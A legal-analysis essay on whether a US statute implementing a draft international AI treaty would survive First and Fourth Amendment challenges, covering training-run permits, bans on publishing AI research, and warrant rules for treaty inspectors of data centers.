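Their objection to unchecked discretion is stronger than the claim that every AI tool is speech. Under *Corley* and *Junger*, the government could defend a control by showing that it was aimed at a model's ability to break into computers. It would also note that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans who lost access could invoke their right to receive information, and Anthropic could argue that a rule covering only one company punished that company for its views. Under *TikTok*, Congress may single out a company for a special danger, but the government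 would have to identify such a danger in Anthropic's models and explain why similar models did not share it.

A treaty statute with a fixed cap would avoid most of these complaints. It would apply to every developer, and a company could calculate whether a run was legal before starting it.

The draft treaty's approval system for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be more vulnerable. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher contrasted the encryption rule with a building permit requirement, a general law that officials might occasionally misuse against a newspaper. A court can wait until they do. The encryption rule put scientists' writing under official review every time, so scientists could challenge it before applying for a license. If training is ordinary conduct, the approval system is like a building permit requirement. If courts see training as closely tied to expression, the statute would need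 strict safeguards.

Fletcher took those safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case. The licensor must decide within a short, fixed time, and the applicant must be able to get prompt court review. The censor may also have to bring the court case and prove its grounds, although justices have disagreed about whether that applies to every license. For content-neutral permits, Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002) relaxed these procedures but still required standards that limit officials' discretion.

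The draft treaty meets some of these requirements. It lets the agency refuse a run for insufficient access to the data, a narrower ground than the foreign-policy interests in *Bernstein*, and it sets a deadline. But the agency can extend that deadline without limit, much as the president could hold an encryption application indefinitely. Congress could respond by having an American agency issue the permits under a firm deadline, with appeals to a federal court. That would work less well under the November text, which gives Chinese inspectors a veto, because a federal judge could order the American official to reconsider a refusal but could not order the Chinese inspector to sign.

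## The Progressive case: bans on publishing and teaching AI research

Article VIII of the draft treaty also restricts research, teaching and publication, to keep better algorithms from undermining the training cap. The nearest American precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The case ended before a higher court could review his decision.

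### The hydrogen-bomb article

Howard Morland was a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons. In February 1979 he finished an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy about the bomb was futile and kept citizens out of a debate they had a right to join. On February 27 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the Department of Energy a copy and asked it to check the technical details.

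Officials concluded that a significant part of the article was secret. One offered to help rewrite those passages so the magazine could print the rest. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

The suit relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so it covers a private writer's work as well as a government laboratory's. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it. The Act makes it a crime to disclose restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a judge to forbid the disclosure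 in advance.

### The test for a prior restraint

Such an order is a prior restraint, which courts had almost never allowed. The leading decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis paper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A state law let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and the county attorney used it against him. The Court struck the law down, five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed for exceptions, such as a wartime government stopping a paper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

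The Court returned to the question in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The Nixon administration wanted to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three, in a short unsigned opinion. It held that any prior restraint carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government had not overcome it. Every justice also wrote separately, so the details of the test must come from the concurring opinions.

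Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed an order blocking publication only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. He left open whether a court could suppress information in peacetime if the information would set off a nuclear holocaust. Black and Douglas would have allowed no such order against the press.

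Lawyers usually quote Stewart's version as the test. Mark and Scher attribute it to the Court's unsigned opinion, but it comes from a concurrence that only two justices signed. It still matters because an order that failed Stewart's test would also have failed the stricter views of Brennan, Black and Douglas, which makes five votes against the order.

White objected to the order "at least in the absence of" a specific and limited authorization from Congress. Justice Marshall based his whole opinion on Congress's two refusals to give the president this power. In a footnote he listed the Atomic Energy Act among the laws in which Congress had acted. If the statute implementing an AI treaty expressly authorized injunctions, it would answer Marshall's objection and perhaps White's, but not those of the other justices in the majority.

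### Judge Warren's decision

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin wrote that the Atomic Energy Act was the most vital difference between Morland's case and the Pentagon Papers case. He also noted that the Pentagon Papers described events at least three years old, and that the government had given no convincing reason why they endangered national security. But he stated in his formal conclusions that he could have issued the injunction without any statute.

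The magazine argued that Morland had only assembled public information. Judge Warren relied on an affidavit from Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb program. Bethe did not believe that scientists outside the program knew the concepts in the article. Warren added that collecting scattered facts takes skill, since an author has to recognize which ones matter and guess correctly what is missing.

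He accepted that building a bomb from the article would take heavy industry and a team of capable scientists, but thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists working on the chain reaction in the 1930s, who overlooked the fact that the neutrons from one fission could cause many more. Nobody noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and he thought that delaying a sixth was worth a great deal even if it would get there eventually.

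Judge Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake. Wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could correct. He called this difference the disparity of risk. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy, and he treated the article as the modern equivalent of publishing troop movements.

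The weakness in Judge Warren's argument is that he never estimated how likely the catastrophe was. If a judge compares only the size of the two possible mistakes, the government will win whenever it names a large enough disaster. He found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable damage", but the immediate effect he identified was faster progress by other countries. Any explosion would have been years away and dependent on a foreign government's decisions.

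Judge Warren disliked the position he was in. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms control group, had warned him in a brief that other technologies, possibly including recombinant DNA, would produce the same conflict. At its suggestion, he offered to appoint a panel of weapons scientists and journalists to mediate, but the two sides did not agree to this, and he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

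While the magazine's appeal was pending, an ACLU researcher found that a sensitive weapons report had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, but the judge refused to lift his order. On September 16, a small Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected public documents on nuclear weapons. It covered much of the same ground as Morland's article. The government dropped its case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on October 1 without an opinion (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* published the article in November.

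Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc* (2009) describes Judge Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for disputes over classified information. It is a precedent only loosely, because a trial judge's opinion binds no other judge. The opinion remains the only decision that squarely applies the First Amendment to the born-secret rule. No public evidence has since linked the article to any country's weapons program, though such evidence would probably be secret.

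### What Article VIII forbids

The drafters modeled the research limits partly on the Atomic Energy Act. *Article VIII* defines five categories of Restricted Research:

- better methods for creating frontier models, where they would improve the models' abilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- training methods that spread the work over many places or run on consumer hardware
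- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for more powerful or efficient AI chips

A division of the treaty's agency sorts this research into Controlled and Banned, and it may move the boundary later. Countries must monitor Controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They must prevent any person or company from doing Banned research. They also may not "assist, encourage, or share" Banned research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by providing chips for it.

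Read literally, that last paragraph binds only governments. The United States could then comply by not funding, teaching or publishing Banned research itself, which would raise few First Amendment problems because the government may decide what it says and pays for. But other countries would have little reason to accept a treaty under which American companies could publish everything the treaty was meant to suppress. They would argue that a government that knowingly lets its companies publish Banned research is helping to share it. Congress would probably face pressure to restrict private speech too, and a statute that did so would be the most open to challenge.

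| Activity in Article VIII | Speech or conduct | Test a court would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| Running banned experiments | Conduct | Rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny if the court finds an expressive element |
| Providing chips or controlled tools, hosting, procuring, most funding | Conduct | Rational-basis review |
| Supervising, facilitating collaboration | Mixed | No protection for directing an unlawful experiment; strict scrutiny for discussing one |
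| Teaching | Speech | Strict scrutiny |
| Publishing | Speech | Stewart's test if the government blocks it in advance; strict scrutiny if it punishes it afterwards |
| Encouraging | Speech | Protected unless it solicits a specific crime or meets the *Brandenburg* test |

Chip sales are the easy case, because a company that ships processors to a secret laboratory is selling equipment, and its reasons for selling do not turn the sale into speech. A research director who tells her staff to start a banned training experiment is using words, but courts have long treated words that carry out a crime as part of the crime. For example, in Giboney v. Empire Storage (1949), the Supreme Court upheld an order against peaceful picketing because the picketers were trying to make a company join an illegal boycott.

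"Encourage" would cause more trouble. A columnist who writes that the treaty is a mistake and that scientists should ignore it is encouraging Banned research in the ordinary sense of the word, and *Brandenburg* protects her. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made it a crime to encourage or induce illegal immigration, because it read those words to mean only deliberately soliciting or assisting a specific violation. A court would probably read "encourage" in an AI statute the same way, which would leave advocacy legal.

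The constitutional test for a ban on publishing depends on whether the government acts before or after publication. In Alexander v. United States (1993), the Court reserved the term "prior restraint" for orders that forbid speech before it happens. Under that definition, prosecuting a scientist after she publishes is not a prior restraint. Justice White wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that he would readily uphold convictions under specific secrecy laws on facts that would not justify stopping publication. A court would still apply strict scrutiny to a prosecution over the content of a scientific paper. In Smith v. Daily Mail (1979), where two newspapers had named a 14-year-old murder suspect, the Court held that a state needs an interest "of the highest order" to punish the publication of truthful information that a newspaper has lawfully obtained.

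AI researchers post their own papers online, often within days of finishing them, and few would mail a draft to the government first as Day did. Officials would seldom learn of a banned paper in time to ask for an injunction, so a statute would have to rely on prosecution after publication or require researchers to submit their work for clearance.

### Mark's argument about classification

In their paper on the law of AI regulation, Mark and Scher discussed the clearance option and proposed the Atomic Energy Act as the natural model for classifying AI research. They concluded that enforcing such a scheme could be a classic prior restraint, which courts would presume unconstitutional. The government could defend it only with hard evidence that a publication met Stewart's test. Everyone in the hydrogen-bomb case knew what the weapon could do, but Mark and Scher noted in 2025 that AI had shown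 no comparable destructive power. They also found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

MIRI, which published *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as "a starting point for future work". Alex Mark, a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work as a mentored project, and the subject is outside MIRI's expertise. The cases still support its main conclusion. Mark and Scher point out that classification alone may not restrain anyone. The Pentagon Papers were classified before the *Times* received them, and the legal restraint began only when the government went to court.

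A treaty statute could go further than that. If Congress required researchers to send Controlled work to officials and wait for permission to publish, the restraint would apply from the start, without a lawsuit. The rule would resemble the encryption licenses in *Bernstein*, and it would need at least the safeguards that courts require of censors.

Mark and Scher also explain why courts have rarely ruled on secret science. Prosecutors who charge someone with leaking a secret may have to reveal more of it at trial, so agencies often fire or otherwise discipline the leaker instead. Even when a leak includes nuclear data, prosecutors tend to use the Espionage Act, as they did in 2008 against Ben-Ami Kadish, an American accused of passing documents to Israel. The born-secret rule has survived for decades partly because the government has rarely tried to enforce it against a private speaker.

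### A danger that accumulates

Few AI papers would meet Stewart's test if it were read literally. An enemy that learns a troopship's route can sink the ship within hours. A paper on training efficiency makes the next generation of models slightly cheaper to train, and any harm would come only after other researchers had combined its method with others and trained a model.

MIRI cites a threefold gain in training efficiency each year. At that rate, a paper that made training 10 percent more efficient would bring a dangerous system forward by about a month, and one that halved the computation needed would bring it forward by more than seven. These estimates hold only if nobody else would have found the method. Several laboratories often reach the same idea within a year, so the real effect is smaller. The government would have trouble showing that any one paper would "surely" cause irreparable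 damage, though hundreds of them together might.

Judge Warren's reasoning gives the government a way around this, because he treated lost time as an immediate harm. A court that accepted that view could find that publishing a major advance in training does immediate damage, since nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Warren also accepted that a synthesis can be more dangerous than its parts, which might apply to a detailed survey of efficient training methods.

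The government could also cite Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976), which concerned an order barring the press from reporting a murder suspect's confession before his trial. Chief Justice Warren Burger applied the *Dennis* formula, which weighs how grave a harm is against how unlikely it is. Under that formula, Stewart's requirement that harm "surely" follow would matter less. But Burger also required proof that the order would work and that milder measures would not. The Court unanimously struck the order down, partly because the trial judge had only speculated about how publicity would affect jurors.

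The categories in Article VIII would fare differently under those two requirements. A method for training a powerful model on thousands of home computers would defeat a treaty built on registering large chip clusters. The government could easily explain that harm, and no chip rule would be an adequate substitute. For ordinary efficiency gains, a judge could ask why Congress did not lower the cap instead. The ban on research outside machine learning would be the hardest to defend, since it covers approaches that may never work and that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

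### Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project

The government's best precedent on teaching comes from terrorism law. Congress has made it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign group that the secretary of state has designated a terrorist organization. The usual maximum sentence was 15 years in prison in 2010, and Congress raised it to 20 in 2015. Material support, as defined in the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), includes "training" and "expert advice or assistance" along with weapons and money. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition bodies such as the United Nations.

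The Court upheld the law as applied to that teaching, six to three. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the government's claim that the law regulated only conduct, because whether the group broke it depended on what the group said to the Kurds. He applied a more demanding test than the one in *O'Brien* and found that the law met it. He reasoned that a violent organization that learns to negotiate can use talks to buy time, and that outside help frees its own resources and lends it legitimacy. He deferred to Congress and the State Department on these points and refused to require specific proof that the lessons would lead to attacks. Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, thought the government had not shown that teaching peaceful advocacy helped terrorism in any significant way.

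Mark and Scher read *Holder* as setting a lower bar than Stewart's, because the government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States. They use *Holder* to defend limits on releasing models. They think it applies better to the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons than to the risk of losing control of an AI system, which some judges may find too abstract.

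In *Brown*, the video game case decided a year after *Holder*, the Court demanded much firmer proof. The two decisions are consistent if they differ because judges defer more on foreign affairs and national security. A statute carrying out a treaty would be closer to *Holder*, although the speakers would often be Americans addressing other Americans.

That last point limits the precedent considerably. Roberts wrote that the law covered only speech to, directed by or coordinated with a designated foreign group. People could still independently say whatever they liked about the Kurdistan Workers' Party. He did not suggest that Congress could ban such speech or apply the same rule to domestic organizations.

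Congress could rely on *Holder* to bar Americans from training or advising listed foreign laboratories that were breaking the treaty, as long as the ban covered only assistance with the prohibited work. *Holder* would do little to support a ban on posting a paper publicly, even if those laboratories could read it.

The terrorism statute offers a useful definition, covering teaching meant to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A similar line in an AI statute would let a professor explain how modern training methods work, but would cover someone who coached a particular team through a banned run. Cases in between, such as a graduate seminar with coding exercises, would be hard to classify.

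### Patents, jobs and grants

The government can require more secrecy from people who accept the obligation in return for something, and patents are the oldest example. Officials have been able to keep some private inventions secret since 1917. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention if a defense agency thinks publication would harm national security, and the inventor can claim compensation. According to the notes to *Article VIII*, the government has put hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents.

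Secrecy orders suggest that Americans tolerate some control of private research, but they are weak evidence that a court would uphold a general ban. Courts have rarely considered whether the orders violate the First Amendment. The patent office also can't impose one on an AI researcher who never applies for a patent. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had invented. The government withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested publicly.

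The government has a stronger legal basis for restricting publication by people who work for it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency, though he had signed an agreement to do so. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court made him hand over his profits, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. The federal government could impose similar terms on the staff of its own AI laboratories, on treaty inspectors and on contractors who see secret work. In the Pentagon Papers case, too, Marshall saw no dispute over the president's power to discipline employees who leak.

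The government can refuse to fund Banned research, and when it does fund a project, it can classify the work from the start. Its power to control the unclassified results of funded research is more doubtful. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington ruled for Stanford University in a challenge to a contract term that would have stopped its scientists from discussing preliminary findings from artificial-heart research without official approval. This was only a trial court's decision, but it suggests that funding research does not give the government unlimited control over a university's speech.

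None of these tools would reach the companies that do much of the leading AI research with their own money and need no federal jobs or grants. Congress could try to require secrecy as a condition of permission to train a model. A company would argue that the government may not make it give up a constitutional right to get a permit, especially one it needs only because of the same statute.

Purely voluntary secrecy raises no constitutional problem. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues withheld papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history by Arvin Quist that Mark and Scher cite, German scientists mismeasured graphite, gave up on it and never obtained enough heavy water to replace it. A few dozen physicists who knew one another could withhold papers voluntarily during a war, but this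 would be much harder in a field with many thousands of researchers, some of whom think the danger is imaginary.

### Is there a right to do research?

The Supreme Court has never recognized a constitutional right to do research, though a scientist whose experiment Congress had banned might claim one, whether or not she meant to publish. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research because it protects academic freedom. But the Court's main academic freedom cases concerned what teachers said and which groups they joined. In Sweezy v. New Hampshire (1957), for example, the Court reversed the contempt conviction of a Marxist economist who had refused to answer the state attorney general's questions about a university lecture.

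The Seventh Circuit came closer in Dow Chemical v. Allen (1982), when it refused to enforce Dow's demand for the notes of University of Wisconsin scientists who were studying a herbicide's effects on monkeys. The court wrote that academic freedom covers scholars in the laboratory as well as teachers in the classroom. The ruling protected research from intrusion, but it did not establish a right to carry out an experiment that the law forbids.

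Other decisions weigh against a right to do research. In Zemel v. Rusk (1965), a man who wanted to see conditions in Cuba for himself challenged a ban on travel there. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, holding that the freedom to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. In 1978 a federal judge in Illinois found no fundamental right to experiment on fetuses.

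The law professor John Robertson argued the same year that the First Amendment should protect research because scientists can't publish what they haven't been allowed to discover. He accepted that the state may regulate dangerous methods, but he was suspicious of laws that forbid an experiment to prevent people from learning the result. Article VIII is open to that objection. Pathogen rules exist because a virus might escape from the laboratory, whereas a small, harmless experiment on training efficiency could be Banned research solely because of what it might teach.

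The government would reply that it objects to what people will build with the result. A court would probably accept that argument for experiments that use large numbers of chips, since these are physical activities that Congress can regulate for many reasons. The argument is much weaker for a mathematician who works out a better training algorithm on paper, without running any code. Her work could fall within the treaty's definition of Banned research before she shows it to anyone. Congress could avoid that case by defining the offense as running certain kinds of experiment on hardware, but the statute would then give the government no power to stop her from publishing the algorithm.

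## Chemical weapons inspections: warrants for international inspectors

The draft treaty depends on inspectors entering private buildings, because a cap on training runs would have little effect if nobody could check who was training what. The Fourth Amendment would require these searches to be reasonable. The United States has already faced this problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also sends international inspectors into private American businesses.

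### The Convention and its critics

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and bans making or keeping chemical weapons. Many chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary uses, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague visit commercial plants.

In a routine inspection, inspectors check that a site's declaration of its chemicals is accurate. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not, at the request of a member country that suspects a violation. The suspected country has no right to refuse, and the organization's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Under the draft AI treaty, by contrast, a majority of the council must approve each challenge inspection.

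Opponents feared that the inspections would reach too far. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* noted that the rules covered users of industrial chemicals as well as weapons makers, reportedly at least 10,000 American sites. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Citizens’ Letter on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) quoted a warning from Robert Bork, who had upheld the embassy sign ban as a judge, that foreign states could demand inspections "without the grounds that are essential for a search warrant".

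The Senate consented to the Convention on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, and attached 28 conditions, the last of which dealt with Bork's objection. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, that condition came from compromise language that Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms pressed on the Clinton administration. Before ratifying, the president had to certify that the government would get a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection. Routine inspections would require an administrative warrant, and challenge inspections a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

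President Bill Clinton gave that assurance the next day in his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The assurance was consistent with the Convention because the verification annex requires a country to give the greatest access it can, taking into account its constitutional duties on searches. The draft AI treaty has no such clause.

### Warrants without suspicion

The two kinds of warrant go back to two 1967 cases. In Camara v. Municipal Court, Roland Camara refused to let San Francisco housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that inspectors need a warrant when an occupant refuses, but that the city could get one without suspecting a violation in Camara's apartment. It had to show that it chose buildings by reasonable standards, such as their age or the time since the last inspection.

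See v. Seattle, decided the same day, extended the warrant requirement to a locked warehouse whose owner had refused entry to a fire inspector. Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) applied it to federal workplace safety inspections. The Labor Department argued that requiring warrants would prevent surprise inspections. Justice Byron White answered that inspectors could apply for a warrant without telling the owner, and that most businesses would probably consent to inspection without one.

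Congress based the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 on these cases. Under the Act, the government must first ask for consent, and the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government gives a judge a sworn affidavit showing that the site must declare its chemicals and that the organization chose it by the Convention's procedures. For the lower-risk plants, software picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what the organization knows about each one. If the affidavit is complete, the judge must issue the warrant promptly.

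For a challenge inspection, the judge must find probable cause that someone has broken the law, and the warrant must describe what inspectors may search and seize. The government must give the judge whatever evidence the requesting country supplied. The president can deny any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, so a president who denied an inspection on that ground could put the United States in breach.

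The Supreme Court's main decision on the 1998 Act, Bond v. United States (2014), concerned how far the Act's criminal ban reaches and did not interpret the Bill of Rights.

Congress took a similar approach to nuclear inspections in 2006. The United States had agreed to an Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that lets the agency's inspectors make short visits, called complementary access, to check what the government has reported. The implementing statute allows an administrative warrant even when inspectors suspect a particular site.

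| Inspection | When the owner learns of it | What the government needs if the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, routine | Within six hours of the organization's notice to the government, or as soon as possible after that | Administrative warrant: the organization chose the site under the Convention's procedures |
| Chemical, challenge | At any appropriate time the government decides | Criminal warrant: probable cause of a violation |
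| Nuclear, complementary access | As soon as possible after the IAEA's request | Administrative warrant: a neutral plan, or specific evidence that a required report is wrong or incomplete |
| Nuclear, where the protocol calls for two hours' notice or less | On short notice | No warrant, if the Fourth Amendment allows entry without one |

The nuclear inspection model, which allows administrative warrants, would suit an AI treaty better than the chemical one. Specific evidence of an undeclared chip cluster would show that the government's register was incomplete, and that would justify an administrative warrant without proof that anyone had committed a crime. But a challenge inspection is often a search for evidence of a crime. In Michigan v. Clifford (1984), the Supreme Court said that investigators who enter a burned house mainly to gather such evidence need a criminal warrant. If Congress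 meant to prosecute the owners of hidden chips, the stricter chemical rule would be legally safer.

No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect, so no American judge has had to decide whether another government's suspicions amount to probable cause. The U.S. government does not appear to publish a count of how often owners have refused routine visits. White's prediction about consent is probably right for chemical companies, which have little to hide and dislike publicity, but it may be wrong for an AI company whose most valuable property is on the machines the inspectors want to see.

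### Could a treaty do without warrants?

Legal scholars debated whether inspections required warrants well before the Convention was finished. In *Arms Control Inspection* (1988), Koplow assessed the methods being considered for American-Soviet treaties under the Fourth Amendment. He concluded that the government could carry out some inspections as planned and others only with a warrant, and that some would be unconstitutional in any form. He wanted negotiators to use the amendment as a guide in drafting verification rules. Edward Tanzman, writing in the *Yale Journal of International Law* the same year, argued that warrantless on-site inspections were constitutional.

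In favor of Tanzman's view, arms control inspections serve an unusually strong interest and look for a narrow range of objects. Other countries also won't open their factories to inspectors if an American judge can keep inspectors out of American ones. On the other side, an administrative warrant takes a few hours and requires no suspicion, so the government gives up little by getting one. Under Reid v. Covert, a treaty also can't waive the warrant requirement. The Senate in effect took Koplow's side in 1997, so Tanzman's view has never been tested under the 1998 Act.

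His argument is strongest for industries that courts call closely regulated. In New York v. Burger (1987), police inspected Joseph Burger's junkyard without a warrant, under a state law aimed at car theft, and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court upheld the search, six to three. It reasoned that owners of closely regulated businesses expect less privacy, and it set three conditions for inspecting those businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also adequately substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

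The Court narrowed the exception in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a five-to-four majority, noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. Hotels did not qualify because nothing inherent in running one posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The city had to let a hotel ask a neutral official to review the demand before punishing it for refusing.

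AI data centers would probably not count as closely regulated today. Federal law doesn't license them or send inspectors to check what they compute. They must follow building codes and pollution rules, but hotels follow similar ones, and Sotomayor thought counting such rules would make almost every business closely regulated.

In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a mining case, the Court rejected the idea that only an old industry can be closely regulated, and so open to inspection without a warrant. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry where the danger is too great to wait for a long history of inspections. If Congress found in a treaty statute that large chip clusters posed a comparable danger, and wrote detailed rules for them, a court could reasonably put them in the same class. Owners would object that Congress had created both the regulation and the exception to the warrant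 requirement in a single act. That objection has some force, but it would also have ruled out warrantless inspections of the first nuclear plants.

The rules would have to be narrow, because a statute that covered every data center would reach buildings that only store photographs or process credit card payments. Burger's third condition would also be hard to meet, because Article VII lets the agency change its verification methods at any time. Congress would have to specify the permitted methods in the statute or have an American agency adopt them by regulation.

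Even a well-drafted statute would help mainly with declared sites. The defendant in New York v. Burger had no license, but he was plainly running a junkyard. An inspector who suspects that a plain warehouse contains chips does not yet know whether its owner is in the regulated business, and a court would probably require a warrant to search it.

### Whose inspectors are they?

An international inspector works for neither the FBI nor Congress, so the government might argue that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to the inspector's search.

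That argument would almost certainly fail on American soil. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads, partly because federal rules encouraged the tests and gave the government a right to the results. A treaty inspection would involve the government much more deeply, because an American statute would force the owner to admit the inspectors and American officials would accompany them. The 1998 Act requires an FBI agent to accompany each inspection team, except at government plants that destroy chemical weapons.

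Treating the inspectors as agents of the government creates a different problem. The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how people who exercise significant federal authority are appointed, and the U.S. government does not appoint an international body's inspectors. Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention raised this objection in the late 1990s. The best answer is to have American officials carry out any coercion. Under an executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary obtains and executes warrants for nuclear inspections at locations that the department regulates, and the IAEA's team inspects once it has access.

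The Appointments Clause objection would be much stronger if Article VII of the draft AI treaty let a foreign official order an American company to switch off its chips. Congress could avoid the objection by having an American official review the agency's finding and issue the order.

### A challenge inspection in Ohio

Suppose Congress copied the rules for chemical weapons into its AI statute, and the agency suspects there is an undeclared data center near Columbus, Ohio. A former employee has reported several thousand chips there, and satellite images show new cooling equipment on the roof.

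Article X of the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require the United States to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's vote to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country. The AI inspectors would also need approval from both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection. Unless the agency kept approved inspectors in the United States, some of the team might arrive after the deadline.

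By 11 a.m. the request has reached the American office in charge, and federal agents are watching the building from the street. Watching from the street is not a search, but Article X would also let officials inspect people and vehicles leaving the building, which the Fourth Amendment doesn't allow as a general practice. In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), police with a warrant for a tavern searched its customers, and the Supreme Court held that they needed a reason to suspect each person. The 1998 Act avoids much of this problem because it doesn't let inspectors search departing staff or their personal cars unless the Convention requires it. Agents could still stop a truck full of server racks if they had probable cause to think it carried illegal chips.

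At noon American officials give the owner written notice, with the evidence that the requesting country supplied, and ask for consent. The company's lawyer refuses. Under the 1998 Act, willfully refusing an inspection is an offense only if the Act authorizes the inspection. Since the Act also lets owners withhold consent without a reason, the natural reading is that refusal becomes an offense only after a judge issues a warrant.

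The judge reviewing the prosecutor's warrant application will ask whether there is a "fair probability" that the building contains evidence of a crime, a lower standard than proof at trial. The council's vote proves nothing by itself, because governments can vote for political reasons. The employee's report is better evidence. In Illinois v. Gates (1983), the Supreme Court let police rely on an anonymous letter about drug dealing after they had confirmed several of its predictions. Utility records showing a large unexplained electrical load would similarly support the employee's story.

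Foreign intelligence would be harder to use. The country that asked for the inspection may refuse to explain how it knows about the chips, and a judge can't give much weight to an unexplained claim. Even if that country's spies hacked the company's network, the evidence might still be usable. In Burdeau v. McDowell (1921), the Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen, because the government took no part in the theft. A court would probably apply that rule to a foreign government acting alone, but not if American officials had encouraged the hacking.

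The judge hears only the government's side. The draft has no provision for a denied warrant. If the judge finds the evidence insufficient, the United States will miss the 9 a.m. deadline and breach the treaty.

If the judge instead signs the warrant at 8 p.m., the team could enter that evening or at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, the twenty-first hour. Federal criminal warrants normally allow entry only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., unless the judge finds good cause for a night search. If the agents had learned overnight that the company was wiping its drives, they could have entered without waiting for the warrant, because courts allow warrantless searches in a genuine emergency.

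American agents enter first, and the inspectors follow to help them. This order matters because of Wilson v. Layne (1999). Federal marshals and local police had taken a reporter and a photographer into a home while looking for a fugitive, and the Court held that officers may bring outsiders only to help execute the warrant. Inspectors who can recognize an AI chip and estimate a cluster's power would meet that test. A diplomat who came to observe might not, unless the warrant named him.

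The warrant also limits what the team sees. Inspectors could count the chips, copy serial numbers and examine logs that show how much computing the cluster has done, but they could not read customers' files unless the warrant covered those files. The 1998 Act generally keeps inspectors away from research, pricing and personnel data, and it bars environmental and workplace safety officials from the team, which reassures owners that a treaty visit won't turn into a general audit.

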